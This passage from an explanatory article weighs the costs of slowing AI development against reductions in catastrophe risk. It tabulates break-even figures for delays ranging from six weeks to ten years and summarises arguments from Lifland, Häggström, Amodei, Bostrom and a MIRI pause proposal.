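| Policy | Delay to very capable AI | Break-even if AI averts 3 million deaths a year | Break-even if AI averts 60 million |
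|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | 2 to 3 days | 0.0002 to 0.0003% | 0.004 to 0.006% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 4 weeks | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.01 to 0.02% | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| Ten-year slowdown | 10 years | 0.4% | 7.5% |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. For the two waiting periods, Lifland projects when AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. These projections are the middle of a wide range, and they assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. If Anthropic waited alone, its rivals might overtake it, as Gan's model suggests. In September, six leading AI and chip companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that commits them to safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

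Supporters of a full pause think these delays are much too short. Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would give humanity only 84 more days before a likely catastrophe, and argues that Anthropic should stop on its own. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is longer than the United States' lead over China. He therefore wants American companies to pause research soon while their government negotiates an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

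A pause need not take away what people already have. The international agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt dangerous advances but leave current, safe applications available. Hospitals could keep using and improving many of their existing tools, so people would forgo only the treatments and services that need more advanced AI.

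People who put patients first worry that slowing AI would delay treatments that could save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide when to have a risky operation. Amodei shares this worry because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year slowdown would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the total risk is 5 per cent could not justify that slowdown. If AI would instead avert 3 million deaths a year, the same person should support the slowdown as long as it cut the risk by more than 0.4 points.

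Even then, a slowdown that is worthwhile overall may still be too long. Suppose the first two years remove 3 points of risk and the next eight remove only 0.1. If each year of delay leads to 3 million deaths, the ten years together easily pass the test, but the last eight would lead to 24 million deaths and prevent only 8 million on average. Each extra year therefore needs its own justification, which becomes harder to give as researchers run out of useful things to do with the time.
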